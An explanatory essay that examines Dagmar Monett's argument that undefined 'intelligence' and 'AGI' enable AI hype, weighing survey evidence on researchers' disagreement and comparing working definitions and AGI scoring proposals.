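# Dagmar Monett's argument that undefined "intelligence" and "AGI" enable hype and misleading claims

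## Who Dagmar Monett is and what the argument says

Dagmar Monett is a professor of computer science at the Berlin School of Economics and Law (HWR Berlin). Much of her research concerns what people mean when they call a person or a machine intelligent. Monett argues that researchers and companies in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "intelligence" without an agreed meaning. She says this encourages inflated claims, confuses the public and policymakers, and makes AI systems hard to assess. Other critics make a similar argument about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a label for AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Monett's published work deals mostly with "intelligence" and "AI", so her argument applies to AGI only by extension, since defining general intelligence requires first defining intelligence.

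Monett built AI programs before she wrote about the word "intelligence". According to her CV of November 2023, she earned a first degree in mathematical cybernetics from Havana University in 1992, with work on an expert system, a program that applies human specialists' rules. She then spent seven years modelling chemical processes at a biomaterials centre in Havana, and took a doctorate at the Humboldt University of Berlin in 2005 on using software agents to configure optimisation algorithms. She has held the Berlin professorship since August 2010. This background doesn't make her right about intelligence, but it does answer the objection that she has never worked on AI systems.

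In 2017 Monett and Colin Lewis, who has a doctorate in behavioural economics and data science, founded the AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI), which ran until 2020. The founders wanted tools for monitoring AI's social and economic consequences, but they also wanted to advance the technology. On its home page, AGISI gave its mission as making "significant advances" in AI research and described the science of intelligence as still in its infancy. The founders reasoned that a better understanding of intelligence would help people build intelligent machines and improve human decisions. They sent written evidence to the UK Parliament's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and surveyed professionals' opinions on definitions in "Defining (machine) Intelligence" (the AGISI survey).

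For some years Monett's research stayed close to that subject. Monett's HWR Berlin staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Dagmar Monett Díaz*, lists a project on defining intelligence in the winter of 2018–19 and another, a year later, on how the concept had evolved. With Lewis and Kristinn Thórisson, Monett edited an issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* on how to define AI, and then a hundred-page issue of commentaries and replies. The later entries differ in focus. They include a 2022–23 project on AI's "promises, fallacies, and pitfalls" and an October 2022 keynote on the "myth" of AI in education at a Council of Europe conference.

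Education has since become one of the main targets of her criticism. In the abstract of *Responsible Realism and Critical AI*, a University of Copenhagen public lecture, Monett criticises institutions that admit the harms of AI tools but still encourage people to adopt them "responsibly" and leave the ethics to each user. She considers some uses of these tools in teaching incompatible with academic integrity.

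### The basic terms

The term "AI" covers more than one kind of technology. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) lists some of them: programs that calculate the likely shape of a protein, choose moves in chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend things, match photographs of the same person, or generate text and pictures. Bender describes them as diverse and unrelated, and finds no precise definition behind the term. So a sentence beginning "AI can now..." may be true of only one program on the list.

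AGI is a narrower term than "intelligence", and people dispute it more openly. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", as Hendrix (2025) notes in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*. This economic definition doesn't specify which work counts as valuable, how much of it counts as "most", or which humans the system must outperform. Google DeepMind has instead proposed a scale of "levels", while experts at other companies quibble with the term itself. Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, reports that there is limited agreement on what AGI means and no clear way to measure it, and that some people regard it as little more than a marketing term. The computer scientist Ben Recht told the magazine that the public has to sort through a mixture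 of marketing, science fiction and actual science. These criticisms of AGI come from other people, though they resemble what Monett says about "intelligence".

"AI hype" means claims about AI that go beyond the evidence for them. Because the evidence changes, a claim that was hype when a company first made it can become a fair description a few years later. Showing that a claim is hype also requires the claim to be fairly clear. If a firm advertises that its program translates contracts with fewer errors than a professional translator, a customer can count the errors. But a customer who is told that the program is intelligent has to ask what that means before looking for evidence, and the firm can choose a definition after it has made the claim.

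Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* draws another distinction that is important in this debate, between two kinds of definition that scientists often confuse. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, while a working definition is a meaning that a researcher chooses to guide a project or a test.

A dictionary defines "child" as something like "a young human being", which matches everyday use and sets no exact age limit. A railway that sells child tickets needs an exact limit, so it defines a child as anyone from five to fifteen. It chooses that range because it suits ticket sales, without claiming to have discovered what a child really is. A neighbouring railway may set the limit at eighteen and be no less correct. The difference causes confusion only when somebody compares the two railways' figures for child passengers, or quotes one of them to people who have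 the everyday meaning in mind.

Wang thinks a dictionary definition of AI is fairly easy to give, as whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is good enough for a journal editor deciding whether a paper falls within the journal's scope. It is useless as a working definition, because a team that set out to build "what AI researchers have been doing" would not know where to begin. Wang argues that every AI researcher therefore has a working definition, including those who think the discussion is a waste of time, and that they reveal it through what they choose to build and how they test it. Wang's own is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and plenty of researchers would reject it.

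Many definitions of "intelligence" exist, so when Monett says that the term has no agreed definition, she must mean that the field doesn't share one.

### The argument in four steps

Monett makes the case across several papers and talks, with different co-authors and different emphases. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence.
2. Without one, it is hard to assess whether a system is intelligent, or how far the field has got.
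3. Vague words let sellers and enthusiasts claim almost anything for a system.
4. Those claims mislead the public and policymakers about what AI can do.

Step 1 is a factual claim about how people use a word, so one can check it by asking them and reading what they write. In *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Monett and Lewis (2018) write that "Intelligence remains ill-defined."

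Step 2 is already a stronger claim than that, because it gives the missing definition as the reason for a difficulty. The reasoning comes from Wang, who argues that people who mean different things by "AI" are unlikely to agree on how to build one, or on evaluation criteria, benchmark tests or milestones. Wang quotes Monett and Lewis on the confusion within the field, but the inference from that confusion to trouble with testing is Wang's. It can be disputed, since someone testing how well a program translates does not obviously need a theory of intelligence first.

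Step 3 contains two claims, that people make inflated claims about AI and that vague words help them do it. Monett and Grigorescu (2024) assert both in *Deconstructing the AI Myth*, where they accuse companies and individuals of changing what "AI" means to suit a product or to attract reporters, investors and users. The first claim could be true and the second false, because people can exaggerate without vague words. Carmakers, for example, have overstated fuel economy even though litres per hundred kilometres is precisely defined. The second claim therefore has to be the more modest one that vague words make exaggeration easier, or make it harder to expose.

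Step 4 also makes two claims, that people hold mistaken beliefs about AI and that loose talk about intelligence causes those beliefs. Surveys of public opinion could show the first, but the second is harder to show because films and novels depicted thinking machines long before anyone had AI products to sell.

Three of the argument's four steps are therefore causal claims, and Monett and her co-authors have come to state them more confidently. Lewis wrote in *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, the invitation to the AGISI survey, that the confusion about AI "may in part be due to" the field's lack of a coherent identity and goal. Seven years later, Monett and Grigorescu wrote that "much of the confusion" stems from the lack of consensus on a definition. Neither text includes an estimate of how much confusion would remain if the field agreed on one.

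### From a better definition to doubts about the word

In the 2017 survey invitation, Lewis treated the lack of an agreed definition of AI as a problem that people could fix. He began with a survey that Michael Wollowski, Peter Norvig and others had published the year before, in which AI educators disagreed starkly about how to define AI. He also quoted the opening of Nils Nilsson's history of the field, where Nilsson concedes that AI may have no agreed definition. The organisers planned to gather opinions from many professions, review the literature rigorously, and so help to create "a unified message on the goal and definition of AI". Lewis hoped this would give researchers an agreed definition, and give journalists, policymakers, investors and the public a clearer account of the field, which would help to dispel myths. The invitation was open to anyone likely to be interested.

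Only Lewis signed the invitation, but Monett shared his hope. Their 2018 abstract repeats the phrase about a unified message almost word for word. Digital Podcast's *Using Artificial Intelligence responsibly in order to change the world for the better* summarises an interview about AGISI's work in which Monett describes the goal as bringing "clarity and understanding" to the definition of AI, and connects it with using intelligent systems better. At this stage she speaks of "intelligent algorithms" without apparent discomfort.

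Wang's distinction shows a problem with the plan from the start. A survey is a good way to arrive at a dictionary definition because it records how people use a word. But the organisers also wanted a definition that researchers would adopt and work from, and counting opinions cannot establish one. If the respondents had agreed, one definition might have served both purposes, but if they disagreed, the survey could describe the disagreement precisely without resolving it.

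The titles of Monett's talks, which HWR Berlin lists with their dates, suggest roughly when her emphasis shifted. In October 2018 she presented arguments for and against different definitions at a conference in London. A month later, in Frankfurt, she asked whether AI could be "freed from the misinterpretations heaped upon it", which sounds like a defence of the field. By June 2021 her title was "The I in AI (or why there is still none)", and in November 2022, at the University of Campinas in Brazil, she spoke on intelligence in machines "or why there is almost none". Titles are thin evidence of what a speaker believes, and these are partly jokes. But the words "still" and "almost" leave open the possibility of an intelligent machine, and imply only that machines are not yet intelligent or have barely begun to be.

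In the 2024 paper, Monett and Grigorescu go further, calling the concept of machine intelligence "fundamentally wishful" and saying that it "has turned fallacious". They use the term "machine intelligence fallacy" for the error of treating this wish as an achieved fact. They put "intelligent" in quotation marks when they apply it to algorithms, and state in a footnote that the algorithms are not intelligent.

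The 2024 paper's position differs from that of the 2017 invitation because its main objection would stand even if the survey had worked. If every AI researcher had accepted a single definition in 2019, the invitation's aim would have been met, since researchers could test systems against the definition and call any that passed intelligent. But they would still be describing software with a word that, in Monett and Grigorescu's view, does not fit it. Their agreement might even make matters worse, because sellers could cite an official definition when they used the word.

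A difficulty with the later position is that saying a machine is not intelligent requires some idea of what intelligence is, and Monett had spent years showing how hard that is to define. The footnote gives no definition and refers the reader to three other works for the reasons. Monett can fairly answer that people often know what a word excludes before they can define it. Nobody needs a theory of sleep, for example, to know that a switched-off lamp is not asleep. But this answer gets weaker as machines do more of the things for which people call each other intelligent. In those cases one would want a definition, because the everyday meaning no longer settles whether the word applies.

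Monett still makes the earlier complaint alongside the later one. The 2024 paper contains both, a couple of pages apart, and the abstract of the Copenhagen lecture still includes a promise of "a common understanding" of terms, although the terms are now "Critical AI" and "Responsible Realism". The demand for a better definition depends on step 1, since there would be nothing to ask for if researchers already agreed, but the charge that "machine intelligence" is a wish could be true even if step 1 were false.

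## The evidence that researchers do not agree on what intelligence is

The claim that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence rests mainly on the AGISI survey, which Monett and Lewis kept open from July 2017 to July 2019. They received 567 responses from people in at least 57 countries, 79.7% of them in academia. Respondents rated nine definitions of human intelligence and nine of machine intelligence, wrote 4,128 opinions, and proposed 343 new definitions.

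These are the final totals, and Monett presented some of them in her 2022 keynote for the Council of Europe. The 2018 paper in which Monett and Lewis called intelligence ill-defined covers only preliminary results. It grew out of a 2017 conference, held less than halfway through the two-year survey.

### What the ratings show

Wang's definition of machine intelligence was the most accepted of its kind, with 58.6% agreement. The most accepted definition of human intelligence was the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's, from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement with 52 signatories that first appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. It describes a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. The definition also includes the words "among other things", which makes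 it easy to accept, because a reader who would add creativity, for example, can assume it is already covered.

The 58.6% majority for Wang's definition does little to rebut Monett, because respondents rated each definition separately and could also agree with several of its rivals. The figure measures how many people found the definition acceptable, which is easier to achieve than getting them to adopt it. It was also the best result among the nine, and about two in five respondents still did not agree. To compare lengths, physicists need practically everyone to use the same metre, and a definition of the metre with 58.6% support would be a serious problem for them.

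A better objection is that the respondents chose themselves. Lewis had asked recipients of the invitation to pass it on to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. People who read the invitation learned that the field was divided before they reached the first question. Lewis also offered to consider respondents' own definitions for a coming paper, with their names alongside, which would appeal most to people who already had one. The totals don't show how much this changed the ratings, but it makes the 343 new definitions less surprising.

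Counting definitions is a poor way to measure disagreement. Monett's keynote slides give three definitions of AI and mention more than 500 others, but that total doesn't show how many of them conflict. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and reference works. They saw strong similarities, and thought that many of the definitions made the same point in different words. A count would treat "the ability to learn from experience" and "the capacity to profit from past events" as two definitions, though hardly anyone would argue over which to use. The ratings are better evidence for Monett's argument than the count, because they record people declining to accept a particular definition.

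### The psychologists' symposia

Monett compares the survey with two symposia in which psychologists tried to define intelligence, one in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 1921 and one that Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman published as a book in 1986.

| | 1921 symposium | 1986 symposium | AGISI survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 14 | 25 | 567 |
| Fields | Educational psychology | Several branches of psychology | More than 15, including computer science, biology and philosophy |
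| Places | US and Europe | US and Europe | At least 57 countries |
| Focus | Predicting behaviour | Understanding behaviour | Computing behaviour |
| Definitions | 14, all of human intelligence | 25, mostly of human intelligence | 343, with human and machine intelligence kept apart |

Monett, Lampe and colleagues (2020), in *Intelligence Catalog-guided Tracking of the Evolution of (machine) Intelligence*, argue that the vocabulary of the symposia may be biased because it comes from only 39 psychologists on two continents, and that the survey may counter this bias. This is a fair argument for the survey's breadth, but comparing the two can't show whether disagreement has grown since 1921. The symposia's contributors were psychologists writing about people, while the survey was open to anyone and also covered machines, so its answers would likely vary more even if opinion within each field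 had not changed.

Some of the psychologists disagreed about more than wording, including whether intelligence is in the individual at all. In 1986 Detterman described intelligence as a finite set of independent abilities that work together as a complex system. In the same volume, Jacqueline Goodnow called it a judgement people make about someone and denied that it was a quality in the individual. Other contributors called intelligence culture-bound or an illusory unity.

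The 1921 contributors had more in common. As Sternberg and Kaufman point out in *Human Abilities*, they stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. One of them, Thorndike, supposed in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* that psychologists sorting examples of human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree fairly well in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but might agree very seldom if they tried to make the division absolute. He considered definitions "pragmatic" and thought it probably unwise to spend much time on drawing sharp lines. The ninety per cent was a guess, but his distinction between agreeing on clear cases and agreeing on where a boundary runs is useful for judging the later surveys.

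Psychologists have also struggled to agree on a definition of intelligence, though Monett and colleagues write that the vocabulary of psychology and neuroscience doesn't suffer from the same lack of consensus as AI's. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the 1986 definitions on Monett's slides. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) also give it little support in *Defining Intelligence*, where they write that attempts to agree on a definition have proven difficult even for human intelligence. They cite Monett and Lewis on the many definitions in computer science, and call for the two fields to work from a common understanding. If psychologists have argued about the word for a century and still built a large science of mental testing, AI researchers' failure to agree is less damning than it first appears.

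### Why people might disagree

Monett has proposed that researchers disagree partly because of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment, in the people assessing the definitions. She presented this thesis at a workshop in Macao in August 2019, in the paper *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding* (Monett, Hoge and Lewis, 2019). In the 2022 keynote, she listed the result as an example of the survey's findings and illustrated it with a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which intelligence is concerned mainly with rational action and an ideal agent takes the best possible action.

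The thesis both supports and complicates step 1. It would explain why capable researchers have not settled on a definition. But if respondents rejected definitions because of a bias, then some of the recorded disagreement reflects how they read the sentences, and their own ideas of intelligence may be closer together than the ratings suggest. The bias would also make it harder to find a definition that everyone could accept, which was the original plan, because writing a clearer definition would not remove the bias.

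Researchers may also disagree because the field's idea of intelligence has changed. Monett and colleagues tested this in a 2020 study by counting words that people use to define intelligence. They searched the titles, keywords or abstracts of 146,585 AI-related papers and the full text of 9,879 papers from IJCAI, a leading AI conference. In the conference papers, "act", "communicate", "perceive", "reason" and "think" became less frequent over the years, while "adapt", "learn" and "predict" became more frequent. The declining words include all three verbs in Patrick Winston's 1992 textbook definition of AI as the study of computations that make it possible to "perceive, reason, and act".

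The word counts don't establish that researchers changed their minds about what intelligence is. "Learn" would become more common because machine learning became the dominant way to build AI systems, whatever anyone thought about intelligence, and a paper can use the word repeatedly without defining anything. Monett and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and accept a reviewer's point that they had not allowed for changes in the words' meanings.

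### Asking the experts to argue it out

Anyone could answer the survey, but for the journal issue on defining AI, Monett and her fellow editors invited experts to comment on an article in which Wang defended his definition. Of the 110 people they invited, 42 declined and 48 never replied, which left 20 commentaries. *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) includes contributions from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning; Roger Schank, who worked on language understanding from the 1960s; and Shane Legg, the co-founder of DeepMind who had collected the seventy definitions. The contributors reached no consensus, and no woman wrote any of the commentaries.

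This evidence has a different weakness from the survey's. Commentators on a target article are expected to criticise it, and anyone who thought Wang entirely right would have had little to write, so the format would have produced considerable dissent however much researchers actually agreed. Also, only 18% of the people invited took part. The rest may have been busy, or may have thought the question not worth their time, which would be a kind of disagreement with Monett.

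Still, the exercise rules out the idea that the survey reflected confusion only among the public and amateurs, and that leading researchers shared a definition. If they had shared one, it would probably have appeared in the hundred pages they wrote about the definition that had just come first in a poll.

### Agreement on the ingredients

The best evidence against Monett's first step comes from a later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. They took ten recurring criteria from Legg and Hutter's collection and other literature, gave each a one-line explanation, and asked respondents which ones were relevant to their own use of "intelligence",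 rather than asking them to judge whole definitions.

Respondents most often chose generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations (86%), followed by adaptability (83%), reasoning (83%) and acquiring knowledge (79%). Only 23% chose having a body in a physical environment. Choices hardly varied with respondents' field, occupation or career stage. Such a result would be very unlikely if the 343 definitions from the earlier survey had reflected 343 different ideas.

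Those percentages overstate how much the respondents agree. They could tick as many criteria as they liked, without ranking them or deciding whether a system must satisfy them all, so each tick commits them to very little. Goal achievement got 55%, so almost half the respondents left out what Legg and Hutter had made the core of their well-known definition. Højer and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot be sure respondents meant the same thing by each criterion.

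In the 1921 symposium, the psychologist Lewis Terman repeated an old complaint that defining intelligence as general adaptability to new problems does not help in judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. If one program picks up new slang within a day and another learns an unfamiliar board game from its rules, two researchers who both ticked "adaptability" could easily disagree about which program has more of it.

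Respondents did disagree about actual machines. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are intelligent. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed, while about 77% of senior researchers said no. When asked about future systems built on similar technology, 40% said they would be intelligent. On a list of living things and machines, the language systems ranked between ants and amoebas by the number of respondents who called them intelligent. These answers concern the systems of late 2024, so the 29% does not measure researchers' opinion of the much stronger models of 2026. The disagreement is relevant to step 1 because people with similar lists of criteria reached opposite verdicts. For each of the three leading criteria, between 54% and 59% of respondents said that the systems lacked it.

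Højer and colleagues also had a self-selected sample. In *Survey*, an open call on a mailing list, Heinrich (2024) told potential respondents that research papers rarely specify what "intelligence" means and that researchers often talk past each other. Most of those who answered worked in universities, mainly in north-western Europe and North America. Another 86 people began but did not finish, and many of them stopped after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean. They may be right, but people abandon online questionnaires for many reasons.

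Only 16.2% of the respondents gave creating intelligent technology as a research goal, and the true share may be lower because the survey probably attracted people interested in intelligence. Those who did were more likely to call current systems intelligent, but the survey can't show whether having the goal leads researchers to that view or the reverse. Most respondents wanted to add to scientific knowledge or build something useful, so the question of what intelligence is may seldom come up in their work.

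### How much of the first step survives

Researchers were still reporting a lack of consensus in 2026. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, blames it on definitions that take humans as their model and don't suit empirical comparison with machines. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write that there is no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI, a term neither survey asked people to define. Their co-authors include Legg, who nearly twenty years earlier had worked with Hutter and found the definitions of intelligence so similar. These statements deserve some discount, because each paper proposes its own solution, and researchers proposing a solution have a reason to stress the problem. Still, the statements make it unlikely that the field reached agreement after Monett's survey closed.

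Step 1 is true if it means that researchers have no common definition precise enough to decide a disputed case. The ratings, the commentaries and the split over language models all support that reading, and only extreme self-selection could have produced all three. Step 1 would be false if it meant that researchers have no shared idea of intelligence at all, since people from very different fields choose much the same ingredients. In 1921 Thorndike guessed that his colleagues would agree on most cases but disagree about exactly where to draw the line, which describes researchers' views fairly well. That disagreement is what matters for Monett's argument, because the products that companies sell as intelligent are the cases on which researchers disagree.

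## Whether AI systems can be assessed without an agreed definition

Much testing of AI systems doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence. A hospital can count the tumours a program misses, and a bank can count the frauds another program misses. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that it makes sense to compare very different systems at a specific application, but says this measures their skill and not their intelligence.

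Step 2 of Monett's argument is therefore false if it means that nobody can assess AI systems without a definition of intelligence. It has to be about broader claims, such as that a system is intelligent, that it is more intelligent than another, or that the field is getting closer to building intelligence. Whether these claims are true can depend on which definition is used.

### Three working definitions

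Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", the most popular definition of its kind in the AGISI survey. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient when it doesn't have time to run such a procedure. Under Wang's three conditions, the system has limited speed and memory, new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and nobody restricts those tasks to ones it already knows how to do.

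Wang defines adapting as using past experience to predict what will happen and to decide where limited resources should go. He judges the attempt rather than the result, so a system that learns sensibly from its past is still adapting even when an unusual event proves its prediction wrong. Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that stays constant, however useful it is, and ordinary software has no intelligence. The computer scientist Peter Stone objects that the definition is not exact, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to understand it. His commentary, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), was invited for the journal issue that Monett co-edited.

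Nobody could make that complaint about the definition in Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. In words, it is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from the whole history of what the agent has seen, done and received as reward.
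- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which returns an observation and a reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
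- Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth, so an agent that fails in simple environments can't make up for it in a complicated one. Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer. It gets a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

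Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and say they are offering a definition, which practical tests can only approximate. Wang objects that the formula sets no limit on computing power. The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construction called AIXI, considers every possible future before each move. Wang points out that intelligence tests have time limits, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

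The software engineer François Chollet proposed a third definition in 2019, which Wang quotes. It equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from that practice. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the quicker learner is more intelligent by this definition.

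### One model, different verdicts

Suppose a company has trained a model that solves very hard mathematical problems. The model no longer changes, and it starts every problem from the same state, so it does no better on its thousandth problem than it would have if that problem had come first.

This model has great skill but no intelligence under Wang's definition. Wang writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at time t and S′(t) for its rate of change, and argues that the everyday idea of intelligence is closer to S′(t). A system that returns to its initial state after each run has a constant S(t), so its S′(t) is zero. Wang calls such a system "computation". Solving harder mathematics would raise the model's S(t) but leave its S′(t) at zero.

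The formula could give the same model a high score or a very low one, depending on what else it can do. If it can do only mathematics, it would score very low, as Deep Blue would. It could score high if it can also work out the rules of unfamiliar games from the rewards it receives while playing. Forgetting each game before starting the next wouldn't lower its score, because Legg and Hutter treat each environment as a separate history. It would lose reward only in an environment that was itself a long series of related problems, where remembering the earlier ones would help.

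Applying Chollet's definition requires knowing how the model got its skill. If it practised on millions of similar problems, its results are weak evidence of efficient learning. The assessment also depends on whether "the system" includes the training process, because the finished model acquires no lasting skills by itself, while the model and its training process together acquired an impressive one.

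The difference is clearer if a rival company's model starts with the same knowledge as the first and gives exactly the same answers in every situation, but needs only a thousandth of the practice. Both models score zero under Wang's definition and equally under the formula. The rival scores higher only under Chollet's definition, and only if the training process counts as part of the system.

Many people would object that anything able to solve such problems is obviously intelligent. Wang traces that view to Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, who took intelligence to mean the ability to solve hard problems. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, another commentary in the 2020 issue, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more than Wang allows, partly because people already call animals and human experts intelligent on that basis.

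A defender of Wang could reply, citing *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), that people who look back at a solved problem often find that the human developers solved it rather than the machine. This reply is persuasive for a program whose developers wrote out the method step by step, but much less so for a trained model that proves something its developers could not prove themselves.

Step 2 is correct in this dispute, because the people in it could agree about every proof the model has written, how its makers trained it and what it remembers, and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. No further experiment on the model would settle that disagreement.

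The definitions are also tied to the research of the people who proposed them. Wang's guides the design of his own reasoning program, NARS, and Legg and Hutter derived their formula from earlier work on AIXI, the agent that scores highest under that formula. Stone finds the fit between Wang's definition and his research elegant and worth copying. Matching a definition to one's research is a good way to run a project, but it gives a rival team little reason to accept the definition as a test of its own system.

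### Does this hold research back?

Wang thinks that confusion about what "AI" means makes it hard to agree on tests and milestones, and that it can also damage a single project when some design decisions rest on one meaning and others on an incompatible one. For example, someone modelling the human mind would want a program to make the mistakes people make, while someone building a useful tool would want to remove them.

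The definition of intelligence also affects forecasts, so two people who expect the same machines can disagree about whether those machines will be "superintelligent", or far more intelligent than people. Wang says that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, superintelligence is possible and perhaps inevitable, because the machines' set keeps growing while the human one stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles for using experience well, he says, a machine built on those principles may be more powerful than its makers but will not have a higher kind of intelligence.

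These arguments show how confusion could do harm, but Wang doesn't measure how much research it has spoiled. He also concedes that many scientific concepts get good definitions only once the research is mature, and that researchers can't stop work until everyone agrees. Physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, notes in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020) that scientists originally thought of atoms as indivisible and of electrons as tiny particles, and that later work overturned the first idea and challenged the second. He thinks one-sentence definitions are acceptable only for dictionaries and quick overviews, and that understanding a subject takes at least an encyclopedia article, a textbook or a research programme. He would rename AI "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition is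 computable. He lists what he means by cognition, including learning, perception, emotion and consciousness, and leaves it to researchers to make each item precise.

The comparison with atoms is only partly reassuring. Experiments could prove scientists wrong by showing that atoms have parts, because the scientists broadly agreed on what they were investigating. Wang similarly says that researchers in other sciences may have competing theories but at least agree on the problems. Splitting an atom taught physicists something about atoms, but building the mathematical model would not have shown whether Wang or Legg was right about intelligence.

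The first panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) argued more boldly in its 2016 report that the lack of a precise, accepted definition "probably has helped the field to grow, blossom, and advance". It said researchers have instead followed a rough sense of direction and an urge to "get on with it". AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021) reproduces the passage.

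The panel does not explain how vagueness would help, but it might encourage researchers to try methods on new problems. If they use "planning" loosely, they may try a method written for planning a shopping trip on designing a machine, which a strict definition might have discouraged. There is little evidence for the claim, though. AI has grown, but nobody can compare it with an AI field that agreed on a definition in 1956. The panel says only that vagueness "probably" helped, and goes on to call a definition important. Stone is the first of the report's seventeen authors, so his commentary four years later is not independent support.

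In that commentary, Stone welcomes working definitions but wants several to coexist. He denies that research without a working definition is "misguided". He also objects to Wang's hope that researchers could learn from a definition how to build an AI, because he doesn't think AI is a "thing" to be built, and certainly not one thing. Rapaport notes that mathematics and physics are fragmented too and have progressed anyway.

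Stone and Rapaport make the stronger case on whether research can continue without an agreed definition. Someone improving speech recognition needs only an agreed measure of transcription errors. But Stone's position does not help anyone assess the progress of AI as a whole. If AI is many things, its progress has to be reported as many results, and a company that announces it is halfway to machine intelligence has no single scale on which to measure that. Stone is disagreeing with Wang, but Monett could use Stone's argument against general claims about AI.

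### Turning AGI into a score

People who talk about AGI usually have a single goal in mind, so the lack of an agreed definition matters more for AGI. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that AI researchers hotly debate what AGI means, and even "whether it means anything coherent at all". She adds that the largest technology companies and entire governments are already making important decisions based on what they think AGI will involve.

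In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues try to solve the problem by specifying a test. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. Their test gives equal weight to ten broad cognitive abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed, which they chose from a long-established psychological theory. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

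This answers the complaint that nobody says what AGI means, because another team can run the tests, dispute an item or show that a score is wrong. The breakdown is also more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which makes it rather like the model in the example above.

The equal weights are a choice. Doubling the weight of long-term memory lowers GPT-5's score to about 52%, and doubling the weight of mathematics raises it to about 61%. These changes are small, which makes the total less arbitrary. The weights matter more to someone who thinks that a system unable to form lasting memories is not generally intelligent at all, because for that person full marks on everything else would not make up for GPT-5's zero in long-term memory.

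*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, raises a deeper objection to using a single number. It describes general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, but concludes that this ability can't be reduced to one quantity, as they reduced it to Υ, without making arbitrary choices. On this view, a system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence, and a high IQ score does not establish broad ability. People can therefore agree on a description of intelligence and still disagree about how to measure it.

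In 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen went further and argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" once people clear away confusions, make fair comparisons and avoid judging machines by human peculiarities.

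Only months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had put the gap between GPT-5 and AGI at 43 percentage points. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also used different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from a theory of the human mind, while the *Nature* commentary includes a warning against anthropocentric bias. One group could accept all of the other's test results without changing its conclusion.

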